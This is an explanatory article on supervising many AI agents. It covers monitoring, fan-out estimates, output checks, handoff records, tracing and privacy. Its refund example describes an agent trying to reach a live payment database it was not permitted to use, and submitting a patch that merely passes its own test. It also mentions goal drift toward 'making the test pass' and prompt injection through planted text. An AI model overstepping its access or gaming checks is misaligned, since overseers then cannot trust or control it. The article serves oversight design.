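# Supervising many AI agents with few people: monitoring, output checks, context across runs and rule enforcement

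## What a supervisory layer is and what it must provide

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal, with limited human direction, by calling tools, which are ordinary programs such as a file editor or a database client. The model reads the goal and the results so far, picks a tool call, receives the result and repeats the process until it stops. A run is one continuous stretch of this work, from start to stop or restart. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation or team has working at the same time, and an operator is a person responsible for directing agents and intervening in their work. Many fleets now do more work than their operators could read through, so organisations put a supervisory layer between the two. This software records what agents do, checks what they produce, carries context from one run to the next and enforces rules.

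Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, breaks an agent into a goal, a "policy generator" that works out courses of action while the agent runs, a memory that persists across interactions, and an interface to the environment. By that definition, a language model without memory is not an agent, and neither is a program that applies a fixed set of corrective steps, however long it runs unattended. The looser definition above leaves memory out because much of an agent's memory can sit outside the model, in files that the supervisory layer keeps. The policy generator makes supervision hard because engineers can't inspect and test an agent's course of action before the agent produces it, as they can inspect and test a fixed program before it runs.

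An operator needs the layer to answer four questions:

- What did the agents do?
- Is the output sound?
- What does the next run need to know?
- What may an agent not do?

### One fault, from report to repair

Agents routinely fix software bugs. OpenAI advertises its coding agent, Codex, for finding and reproducing a bug, building and validating the fix, and handing over a change for review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that one OpenAI team spent five months building and shipping an internal product in which Codex wrote every line of code. According to InfoQ (2026), a small group of engineers guided the agents through pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review.

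In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop gives 10% off with a voucher. A customer buys three items at €3.33 each, pays €8.99, returns everything and gets €9.00 back. The program takes the discount off the whole order when it charges (€9.99 less 10% is €8.991, which rounds to €8.99), but off each item when it refunds (€3.33 less 10% is €2.997, which rounds to €3.00, or €9.00 for three). Someone files a fault report, and an operator assigns it to an agent.

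Before the agent starts, the layer opens a trace, the linked record of every step in the task, and enters the goal, the operator responsible and the agent's permissions. The agent may read the code, edit a separate copy and run tests, but it may not access the live payment database. The layer also supplies a handoff record, a stored account of the goal, state and decisions from an earlier run. This one includes a warning that a previous agent broke the tax reports by changing the rounding function that the whole shop shares.

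The agent writes a test that repeats the customer's order, and the test fails, as it should. The layer records each model call and tool call. To get more examples, the agent then tries to query the live payment database. A policy engine, software outside the agent that permits or refuses each proposed action, blocks the query. The agent uses test data instead, edits the refund code, gets its test to pass and reports that it has fixed the fault.

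The agent's change actually subtracts one cent from every voucher refund with more than one item. That is right for three items at €3.33 but wrong for six, where the shop would refund €17.99 on a payment of €17.98. The layer reruns the tests on a clean copy of the code. It also generates a few hundred orders to test the rule that a full refund must always equal the payment. The order with six items breaks this rule. The layer returns that order to the agent, which rewrites the code to discount the order as a whole, and the second version passes. The operator receives a pull request with the change, the check results and a note of the refused query, and approves it. Finally, the layer stores a new handoff record noting what the agent changed, why it left the shared function alone, and that nobody has yet tested partial refunds.

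If the supervisory layer kept no record, the repair would still arrive, but the operator would never learn that the agent tried to reach customers' payments. If the accounts became inaccurate months later, nobody could reconstruct how the agent came to its change. If the layer kept the record but did not check outputs, the one-cent patch would arrive with a passing test and a fluent summary, and the operator would have to redo the arithmetic or trust the patch.

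Without context from earlier runs, the agent that takes on partial refunds next week may well change the shared rounding function and break the tax reports again. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that with long-running agents "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes one remedy, a directory of files that Claude can read and update across sessions.

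If no rule blocks the query, it runs. Foster separates capability from authority. An agent may be able to delete a database without anyone having authorised it. Even a perfect record of the deletion would reach the operator only after the data was gone.

### One person, several machines

This arrangement is older than language models. In the 1960s, engineers who controlled machines remotely had to deal with time delay. An operator on Earth waits more than two seconds to see a device on the Moon respond. A National Academies history credits Ferrell and Sheridan with a solution in 1967, which they named supervisory control. The person gives an instruction, and a computer near the device makes the fast corrections. The method also helped when there was no delay but the device had to react faster than a remote operator could, for instance to avoid dropping an object. By 1978, Sheridan and Verplank,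 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were applying it to the manipulators and sensors of undersea vehicles.

The name "supervisory" comes from the office, where a manager gives general directives and staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, apply the analogy to machines and note that one supervisor with one computer may serve many low-level controllers. They divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better.

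Sheridan and Hennessy also say that a system should give its supervisor all the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form. It should alert the supervisor to conditions that need attention and suggest possible actions, or at least lay out their likely results. This still reads as a fair specification for an operator's screen. It helps less with judging whether the output is sound because, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Sheridan's framework grew up around physical systems with a clear ground truth. A refund patch is harder to judge than the position of a valve because it can look right and be wrong, so a layer for agents needs a separate check on output.

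### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how such an arrangement affects the person in charge. A designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them from the system by automating every task he knows how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and must also monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

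Both duties are harder than they look. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after months of only watching. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong with the process, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average. They also need a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this, but someone who must act at once in an emergency doesn't have that time.

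Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

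Not all of this applies to agents that write software. The fine manual control of a chemical plant has no close counterpart in code review. Stopping an agent that works on a separate copy of the code does little harm, and Bainbridge preferred automatic shut-down wherever it is simple and inexpensive. The rest seems to apply fairly well. An engineer who no longer writes refund code will be slower to see why a refund patch is wrong, and she sees only the cases that neither the agents nor the automatic checks could settle. An organisation also cannot give the monitoring to someone with less training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, repeats her point that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for.

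### Why ordinary monitoring misses agent failures

Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. Her remedy was that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Ordinary software monitoring depends on failures that are obvious in roughly this sense. It counts crashes, error codes, slow responses and exhausted memory. The one-cent patch would not show up in these numbers, because every command succeeded and the run ended normally. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives a real example. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ended tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. From outside, such a run looks finished. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding context resets to the harness, the software that runs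 the model in its loop. They also warn that a harness encodes assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go stale as models improve. The same is presumably true of a supervisory layer.

Foster gives two more reasons why the usual tools fall short. First, when a conventional program fails, an engineer looks for a faulty call or a failed assertion, but an agent's failure may lie in a series of individually reasonable decisions that added up to a bad result. Second, an agent reads outside material, such as a web page or an email, the same way it reads instructions, so an attacker can plant text there that redirects the agent. The usual isolation mechanisms detect nothing because no program breaks into another and no access rights are transferred.

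The layer must also make each check at the right time. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents through their system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), separates what a run should do from what it must never do. Nobody can tell whether an agent has met an obligation until the run ends, but a single system call is enough to show that the agent has done something forbidden. In the refund case, the layer had to judge the database query before it ran, but could judge the repair only after the agent had finished it.

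### Whether observing counts as supervising

Engineers use "observability" to mean records that let someone outside a system work out what is going on inside it. They disagree about how much of supervision observability covers.

Cruz (2026), in *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, calls observability tools "inherently retrospective" because they collect data for later inspection and do not alter what the agent does. Once an agent has reached a state from which it cannot recover, a log can explain the failure but not repair it. Cruz therefore asks for a separate layer that operates during execution, intervenes actively, and reasons over the history of the run instead of the latest step alone. This definition excludes VIGIL, a system that analyses agents' logs and can trigger repairs or call in a person, because VIGIL acts from outside the loop after it has detected a failure. It includes Adaptive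 Focus Memory, which compresses and reweights the text a model sees while the model works. That is an odd result for anyone concerned with oversight, because a system can meet the definition without an operator ever needing to look at it.

Other writers give priority to records of what agents do. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, holds that nobody can debug, audit or improve an agent that leaves no inspectable traces. In effect, it also treats records as useful during the work, since a failed tool call can trigger a note in memory and a delay can make the harness switch to another protocol. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, acknowledges that most current tools stop at monitoring and argues that observability should extend to resolving failures. Its main method is the checkpoint, a saved state to which an agent can return before it resumes with corrections. *IACT*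 (2025), a developer's white paper, describes a system in which the user can pause the work at any point and insert a message to the active agent. This is possible because the agents take turns and produce one readable log, an arrangement that suits one person following one task but would not suit a fleet working in parallel.

Much of the disagreement is about what the word observability covers. Cruz says that a runtime layer complements observability tools, and a system that intervenes must first observe something. The harder question is who should intervene, and how often. Baum and colleagues argue that a person who approves each action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, while a person who reviews overall patterns learns of some harms too late. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. They move most of the human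 work to before and after the run. The person sets rules and escalation conditions, software applies them, and the person then inspects the results and revises the rules. In Sheridan's cycle, this means the person does mostly planning, instructing and learning, and less monitoring, the step that Bainbridge thought people did worst.

Baum and colleagues describe the method philosophically but do not test it, and it depends on somebody foreseeing which actions need a rule. Still, it fits the refund case better than only keeping a record or constantly intervening would. The bad patch was on a separate copy of the code, so a later check could catch it without any harm to customers. If the database query had been a deletion, a later check would have come too late, and only a rule already in force could have helped.

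## Estimating how many agents one person can supervise

Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can keep working at once. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) estimates it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress while its operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The paper mostly uses the term "interaction effort" for the latter, because much of the work is mental and can't be timed directly.

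One cycle of work and attention lasts NT + IT minutes, and the operator is busy for IT of them. Each robot therefore takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. The operator has no time left when the number of robots reaches

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so fan-out is 30 / 3 = 10. A car has a neglect time close to zero, so one person can drive only one at a time.

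A year later, Olsen and Wood changed the numerator in *Fan-out* to activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress between one command and the next. If the robot keeps moving while the operator deals with it, its activity time is 30 minutes and the answer is still 10. If it stands still, its activity time is 27 minutes and the answer is 9. An agent that has stopped to ask a question is like the robot that stands still, so in the example nine agents work while the operator attends to the tenth.

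### Why the formula tends to be optimistic

Olsen and Wood made the change because their estimates of neglect time kept coming out too long. They had placed robots at random points, given them random goals and timed them until they got stuck. Videotapes of people using the robots showed that operators saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. Operators also set shorter goals because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. An organisation that bases neglect time on the longest its agents can run untended will probably overestimate it too.

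Interaction time also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing a robot, recalling what it was doing, deciding what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. If each additional agent adds ten seconds to every interaction, fan-out in the example drops from 10 to between 7 and 8. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that the effort of recovering context limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

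A longer neglect time is not always an improvement either. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down. They also imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but needs its orders in formal logic, so the operator spends the saved time writing them. For agents, the everyday equivalent is a long specification. An agent that works alone for four hours after an hour of specification has a fan-out of 5, half that of the agent that stops every 27 minutes.

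Interaction time is hard to observe, so Olsen and Wood estimate it indirectly. They give a person more robots than anyone could handle, count at regular intervals how many are active, and divide activity time by the average count. A team could do the same with its traces. If its agents work for 27 minutes between instructions and an operator with more agents than they can handle keeps an average of six active, each interaction takes about 4.5 minutes, even if the operator spends only three of those minutes at the keyboard. The estimate is wrong when agents are idle because no work is available to them. For example, if two agents need to edit the same file, one may sit idle even when the operator has attention to spare.

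### Adding the time to read the output

Somebody may also have to read the code, contract or report that an agent produces. The basic formula has no term for this reading, but one is easy to add.

In an hour, the agent in the example goes through two cycles and takes 6 minutes of the operator's time. If the operator also spends 9 minutes an hour reviewing its output, the total is 15 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 60 / 15 = 4. If review takes only 3 minutes, the total is 9 minutes and the operator can supervise 6 agents, with 6 minutes to spare. Both figures assume that the agent continues with other work while the operator reviews its output.

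Cutting review time can therefore raise fan-out more than making agents more independent. If each agent's work takes 9 minutes an hour to review and agents can work alone for 57 minutes instead of 27, each needs only one 3-minute interaction an hour, and fan-out rises from 4 to 5. If agents still work alone for 27 minutes but review falls to 3 minutes, for instance because automatic checks run before the operator sees anything, fan-out rises from 4 to 6. More independent agents may also produce more to read, which would make the gain from longer runs even smaller.

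### Why an operator cannot be fully booked

The estimate so far assumes that the operator is never idle and no agent ever waits, which would require each agent to stop exactly when the operator finishes with the one before. Real agents stop at irregular times and their questions vary in length, so requests bunch up.

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate of the delay. If requests arrive at random, one person handles them in turn, and the time each takes also varies at random, then

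mean wait = service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the person's time in use and service time is the average time per request. At 50% the mean wait is one service time. At 80% it is four and at 90% it is nine. With 3-minute requests, an agent would wait 27 minutes for an operator who is busy 90% of the time, as long as it had worked. The wait halves if every request takes exactly the same time. It grows if most requests are quick and a few take an hour, which sounds more like software work.

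This formula assumes that new requests keep coming at the same rate however long the queue gets. That is reasonable for a shared review queue fed by a large organisation, but too pessimistic for one operator with a small fleet, because an agent that is already waiting sends no new requests. The same theory also covers small fleets, and the table applies it to the example, assuming no output review and times that vary randomly around averages of 27 and 3 minutes.

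| Agents | Operator's time in use | Mean wait per request | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes | 4.3 |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes | 5.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 15.9 minutes | 8.8 |

An operator with ten agents has only seven or eight at work. Adding five more agents raises that number by about one and increases the wait for each request from roughly 6 minutes to 16.

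Whether a wait matters depends on the request. An agent that has finished tidying old code can wait until tomorrow, but one that has found customer data in a public folder cannot, and the two requests may look alike to the operator. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, relays an engineer's comparison of agents to children who announce an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with equal alarm. Sorting such requests is part of designing escalation, but it does not help an operator who is in the middle of an hour-long problem. In the example, most of the other agents would have stopped before that hour was over. Bainbridge's point that people need a lighter workload when something has gone wrong is another reason to leave the operator spare capacity.

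A team that plans to use only 45 minutes of each operator's hour would assign each operator 7 agents instead of 10 if there is no review, 5 instead of 6 with 3 minutes of review, and 3 instead of 4 with 9 minutes. Holding back a quarter of the hour is a judgement, not a result of the theory, and the reserve should be larger where a late answer does real damage.

Queues of this kind already exist. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* reports figures on 8.1 million pull requests from LinearB, a company that sells engineering analytics. The slowest quarter of pull requests written by agents waited at least 17.6 hours before anyone picked them up, compared with at least 3.4 hours for the slowest quarter of those written without AI. A shortage of reviewers alone would not explain that gap if both kinds waited in the same queue. Reviewers seem to leave agents'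 work until last, perhaps because they expect it to take longer or to be worse.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Staff at Anthropic already direct many agents, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The study combined employment records and logs of agent use with calendars, workplace messages, hiring notes, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. In March 2026, the total hours worked by agents passed those worked by people. By August, the agents that employees direct themselves worked six hours for every human hour. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

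About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person. In staff's own use of Claude, the share of interactive sessions devoted to what the study calls "meta-work" rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Meta-work includes writing specifications for runs with several agents, building monitors, and setting one agent to review another. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

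The fan-out calculation should count meta-work as time that the operator spends on no particular agent. If meta-work takes 12 minutes of each hour, 48 minutes remain, and an operator who could supervise 4 agents can supervise 3. The 22% figure cannot be used directly in this calculation because it is a share of sessions, not of working time. Meetings also reduce the time available for supervision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, though some of the increase comes from the company's growth.

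The study also estimates that non-technical employees would need about half of the work week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein reports that the researchers counted the tokens (word fragments) the agents produced, took each as 0.75 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. By Hochstein's figures, reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

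The 424 hours of reading correspond to about 8.5 million tokens per person per week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would cover about 9% of that, and one who set aside ten hours would cover a little over 2%.

These figures assume that someone reads everything the agents write, which few people would want. An agent may write many commands and drafts before producing a short patch, and nobody needs to read them all. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and people check contract clauses or refund calculations far more slowly. The estimate is therefore good evidence that engineers cannot read everything, but a poor guide to how long proper review would take.

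### How the study counted hours and waiting

Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains how the researchers counted six agent hours for every human hour. They assumed that each person works 40 hours a week. They then added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task), including time spent using tools but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio therefore does not mean that there were six agents per person.

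At six to one, a 40-hour work week corresponds to 240 agent hours. That could mean six agents running during office hours, or fewer than one and a half running day and night. An agent that splits an hour's work among five subagents also adds several hours to the total, though its operator may deal with only one agent. If employees actually work 60 hours a week, the ratio falls to four to one. The 30-minute rule also suggests that waits of less than 30 minutes count as agent work. Diario TI warns that the comparison does not measure equivalent work, and a team should not treat the six-to-one ratio as a fan-out.

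The 80% figure needs similar care. A literal count of the time agents spend waiting for a person would include agents that have finished their task in a session nobody closed, as well as those that have stopped for an answer. Suppose an agent works for two hours in a day, waits a total of one hour for answers, and then sits in an open session for seven hours overnight. It has spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting, but only one hour of that held up any work. Without the overnight gap, the share falls to a third. Hochstein adds that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business at all. An idle agent costs little compared with an idle engineer, so a company might reasonably accept a lot of idle agent time.

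One developer's log shows how much the measured share of active time depends on what counts as active. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night of 14.6 hours in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another. The model was active for 26% of the time, but that figure excludes any time when a tool was running, whereas the Anthropic researchers counted active tool use as agent work. Blahunka totalled tests, builds, checks in the phone simulator and idle time separately. None of the steps he lists involved a person, since another agent approved the plans and merged the results. After a few changes, his next run produced twice as many features. Delays like these are a reason to speed up tests rather than hire another operator, who would not reduce them.

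Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not. Output rose after adoption. On quality, Dominguez reports that engineers later removed or reversed agents' code at the same rate as code they had written by hand in the same month and directory. This is only partly reassuring, because engineers reverse the faults they notice, and they will presumably notice fewer if they read only a small part of the output. Adoption was also not random, and Anthropic is studying its own product in its own offices shortly before a planned stock market listing (mentioned in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*). The study shows convincingly that attention is scarce in one unusual company, but it does not provide a number of agents per person that others could copy.

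### The human-agent ratio

Managers would like to know how many agents one person can supervise. In its 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on working life, Microsoft proposed a measure called the "human-agent ratio". It said companies should decide, for each role and task, how many agents they need and how many people are needed to guide them. This is a sensible planning question, but an outsider can learn very little from a ratio alone, such as one person to ten agents.

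The number of agents per person depends on whether the count covers a single moment or a whole run. Blahunka's setup had one manager agent, a new agent for each feature and two reviewing agents for each change. At most four agents were involved at any moment, but there were 34 over the whole night. One person was responsible for all of them, so the ratio could be one to four or one to 34.

Task length and error rate matter more than the number of agents per person. One person supervising ten agents gets one bad result every two days if each agent delivers one result a day and 5% are faulty. The same person gets 64 bad results in an eight-hour day if each agent delivers a result every half hour and 40% are faulty.

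The 40% is plausible. In an Anthropic analysis of usage from November 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, Claude succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and newer models have probably raised both figures. The lower success rate on longer tasks still matters for fan-out. Longer tasks interrupt the operator less often, which raises the estimated fan-out, but they fail more often and leave more work to inspect when they do.

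How many agents one person can supervise also depends on how much harm a missed error would do. An operator whose agents correct spelling in help pages can read only a sample, since a missed error would briefly irritate a reader. If the agents change how a shop pays refunds, the operator may want to see every change. In an earlier survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers (Anthropic, 2025), most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work and kept a closer watch where mistakes would be serious.

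Anyone who reports a ratio should therefore include these facts and the minutes of review each agent receives. Without them, the ratio is also a poor target, because a team can raise it without improving its agents or checks. In the earlier example, an operator who stops reading the output goes from four agents to ten.

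## Recording what every agent does

An operator who reads only a small part of what agents produce needs a full record to check when something looks wrong. This record is called a trace, and it consists of spans, which are single timed steps such as a model call or a tool call. Engineers first used traces to follow a customer's request through the many programs behind a website. Traces also suit agents because one agent can hand parts of a task to others.

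### One task with two subagents

OpenAI's documentation page *Tracing* describes a recorded session in which a main agent started two subagents. One ran a command, and the other fetched two documents from Notion, a note-taking service. The work took 97 seconds and produced 24 spans: three for the agents, 11 for model calls and 10 for tool calls. The table shows eight of these spans, with short invented identifiers instead of the long random ones that real systems use.

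| Span | Parent | Step | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | Main agent | 97 s |
| a2 | a1 | Call to a test tool | 0.09 s |
| b1 | a1 | Subagent A | 24 s |
| b2 | b1 | Command | 2 s |
| c1 | a1 | Subagent B | 21 s |
| c2 | c1 | First document from Notion | 2 s |
| c3 | c1 | Second document from Notion | 2 s |
| a3 | a1 | Final model call | 6 s |

Every span also has the same trace identifier, say t7. To draw the whole task, a program collects all spans marked t7 and attaches each one to its parent. An operator who wonders why an agent fetched the second document can follow c3 to c1 and then to a1, which contains the user's request. The start times show that the two subagents ran at the same time.

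### When the identifier is not passed on

When the main agent starts a subagent, the main agent's software has to pass on the trace identifier t7 and its own span identifier a1 so that their spans can be linked. The subagent's software then marks its spans t7 and enters a1 as the parent of the first one. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, puts both identifiers in one line of text. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, passes this line to the agent's process when it starts, and the process forwards it to every shell command it runs.

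If the line goes missing, the subagent's software creates a new trace identifier and starts a separate trace. OpenAI's session would then leave three traces, of 13, 4 and 7 spans. The first would show that the main agent asked for two subagents and waited for them, but not what they did, and it would account for only half of the 252,468 tokens. Subagent A's command would be in a trace that doesn't record the goal or the operator. If that command had deleted a customer table, someone would have to guess from the time of day which task it belonged to.

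*Observability and monitoring for agentic systems*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists such fragments among the common problems. Some gaps result from how the products work. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, does not send the identifier to third-party model providers. LangChain's *Trace with Claude Managed Agents* describes a tool that records only the top level of a session and does not yet fully trace subagents. A team can look for breaks by counting traces that start without an assigned task. A trace that starts with a subagent or a bare command is probably missing its parent.

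Even an unbroken trace may cover only part of a task. OpenAI starts a new trace for each turn, the cycle of work that follows a message, so a repair that takes 30 messages produces 30 traces. The supervisory layer therefore needs to attach its own task identifier to all of them.

### What each record should hold

| Field | Why an operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | To find everything else that a faulty version did |
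| Person or agent it acts for | To establish who asked for the action and whether they had the authority |
| Model and version of its instructions | To explain why behaviour changed when the task did not |
| Tool and arguments | To see exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Result | To tell a refused deletion from a completed one |
| Data read | To find the source of a wrong figure or a planted instruction |
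| Memory read or written | To find later runs that relied on a false note |
| Cost and time | To notice an agent that repeats the same step for hours |

Records can easily fail to show which person is behind an action. Anthropic warns that its records identify the credential a service uses to call the model, not the end user. If 500 employees use one internal service, all their agents appear under the same name until a developer adds the user's identity to each call. When agents start other agents, the record should name both the immediate caller and the person at the top of the chain.

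### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

If teams name these fields differently, a dashboard built for one agent may not work for the next. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats and names for the records software sends out. In May 2026 it reached "graduated" status, the highest level at its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. *OpenTelemetry graduation sets stage for AI observability* (2026) calls it the default way for modern applications to emit such records.

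Its conventions for generative AI are less mature. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, the data source, and the tokens read and written. It also has separate fields for the model an application requested and the model that responded. Instructions and messages are "opt-in", so software records them only if someone switches them on. The listed operations include calling a model, creating or invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving data, but not changing a goal, reading or writing memory, or escalating a case to a person. TinyFish's critique, *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, adds that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what limits.

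OpenTelemetry still marks this part "Development", which means names can change. Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model provider. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 moved the conventions to their own repository. That repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). In October, Fngi's practitioner post *Day 29｜展望* (2026) still described the conventions as in Development and the part on cooperation between agents as unsettled.

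Fngi also points out that if three of ten agents move to software that uses a new name, a dashboard chart that filters on the old name drops those three without showing an error. Fngi advises teams to convert all names to one form when they export records, and to check regularly that their dashboards cover the data they should. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), fitting the conventions to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. The project is testing whether agents can do much of this work while engineers review the plans and the code.

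### What MI9 adds

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the bank Barclays, extends OpenTelemetry's conventions with three groups of events. Cognitive events include starting a plan, setting a goal and reading memory. Action events include calling a tool and requesting access. Coordination events include messaging another agent, starting a subagent and escalating to a person. Each event also carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies.

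In one of the paper's examples, an investment agent reads a note from memory, then revises its plan for a portfolio. A trace that follows the April conventions would show the model calls and any later trades. MI9's schema would also record the change of goal and the memory read just before it. The difference is smaller for subagents, because OpenTelemetry already has a span for invoking an agent.

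However, something has to produce these events. A tool call is a request that software can intercept, but a model may drift from "fix the refund" to "make the test pass" without stating the change in its output. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some frameworks expose an agent's inner steps, while others mostly expose its actions. A trace without a goal-change event is therefore weak evidence that the agent kept its goal.

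In tests on 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% for OpenTelemetry combined with a policy engine. About 82% of MI9's detections came with a full chain from reasoning to outcome, compared with 45% for the OpenTelemetry version. The test design favoured MI9 on both measures. Language models generated the scenarios and logs and scored the results, and the OpenTelemetry version received only steps such as database and tool calls, without the events about reasoning. The tests suggest that such events help explain a violation, but they don't show that anyone can collect them reliably from real agents.

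### A storage estimate

Spans are small unless they include the text that agents read and write. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK records durations, model names and tool names but not this text. With those settings, the trace of the refund repair would show that the agent called a database tool, but not that it requested customers' payment records. A model could summarize the text instead, but it would have to omit details before anyone knew which ones mattered.

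Suppose a fleet of 100 agents completes 10,000 turns a day, each like OpenAI's session. Assume a span without text takes 1 kB and a token 4 bytes. Almost 99% of the session's tokens were input, most likely because a model usually receives the whole conversation again at every call. A team that saves every input stores the same text many times. Saving each agent's conversation only once would mean keeping roughly 70,000 to 105,000 tokens per turn, depending on how quickly the conversations grew.

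| What the team keeps | Per turn | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without text | 24 kB | 0.24 GB | 88 GB |
| Spans, with each conversation stored once | 0.3–0.4 MB | 3–4 GB | 1.1–1.6 TB |
| Spans, with the full text of every model call | 1 MB | 10 GB | 3.8 TB |

Assuming it costs $1 to take in and index a gigabyte, the fullest version of the record costs about $10 a day. Assuming a million tokens cost $1, the agents' model calls cost about $2,500 a day. Discounts for repeated input might cut the cost of the model calls by 90%, to about $250, but even then the record would cost only about 4% as much as the calls.

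The volume of text from other fleets can be estimated at about 4 GB per billion tokens. Agents at Anthropic write about 8.5 million tokens a week for each engineer or researcher. If they read and write in the same proportion as in OpenAI's session, the text they read and write would total about 3 GB per person per week.

### Samples and retention

With spans this small, teams have little reason to discard whole runs, although they often keep only a sample of traces to save money. If a team keeps a random 1% of turns and five of the day's 10,000 go badly wrong, the sample has about a 5% chance of including any of them.

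Software can instead hold a turn's spans in memory until the turn ends, then keep them only if the turn contains an error or an unusual cost. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a practitioner's account of the program that receives and forwards these records, warns that memory runs short when load is highest, so the heaviest losses happen during the worst incidents. Such a filter would also have discarded the run that produced the one-cent refund patch.

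Sampling does more damage when each component decides for itself what to keep. *There's a lot of bad telemetry out there* (2025), a set of slides, lists spans without parents and half-stored traces as results of inconsistent sampling. If three services each independently keep their spans for a random 10% of tasks, all three parts survive for only one task in a thousand. The services should all follow one sampling decision, passed along with the trace identifier. For most fleets, it seems sensible to keep every span, sample the text of routine work, and always keep the full text of irreversible actions, such as payments.

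How long to keep a record and how long to keep it searchable are separate decisions, as *The mirror is part of the machine* points out. A team may need to keep audit records for 90 days without keeping every line in a fast index that long. The right period depends on how long faults take to discover. A team might notice a wrong refund rule only in the annual accounts, so it could keep spans for well over a year but text for a few weeks. Some systems also have a legal minimum.

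### Privacy

Recording full text creates a second copy of whatever the agents read, such as customers' letters or passwords in a settings file, and more engineers may have access to that copy than to the original. Anthropic advises leaving this text out unless the organisation has approved its record-keeping system for such data. AWS recommends audit logs that nobody can alter, with personal information removed.

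The removal has to happen before logging, because once a customer's address is in a log that nobody can alter, the organisation cannot delete it at her request. Another option is to keep text in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion dates, and to put only a reference to it in the permanent span. Fngi sees a consensus forming around a similar approach, with text in separate events instead of in the fields of a span.

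### Records that the agent does not produce

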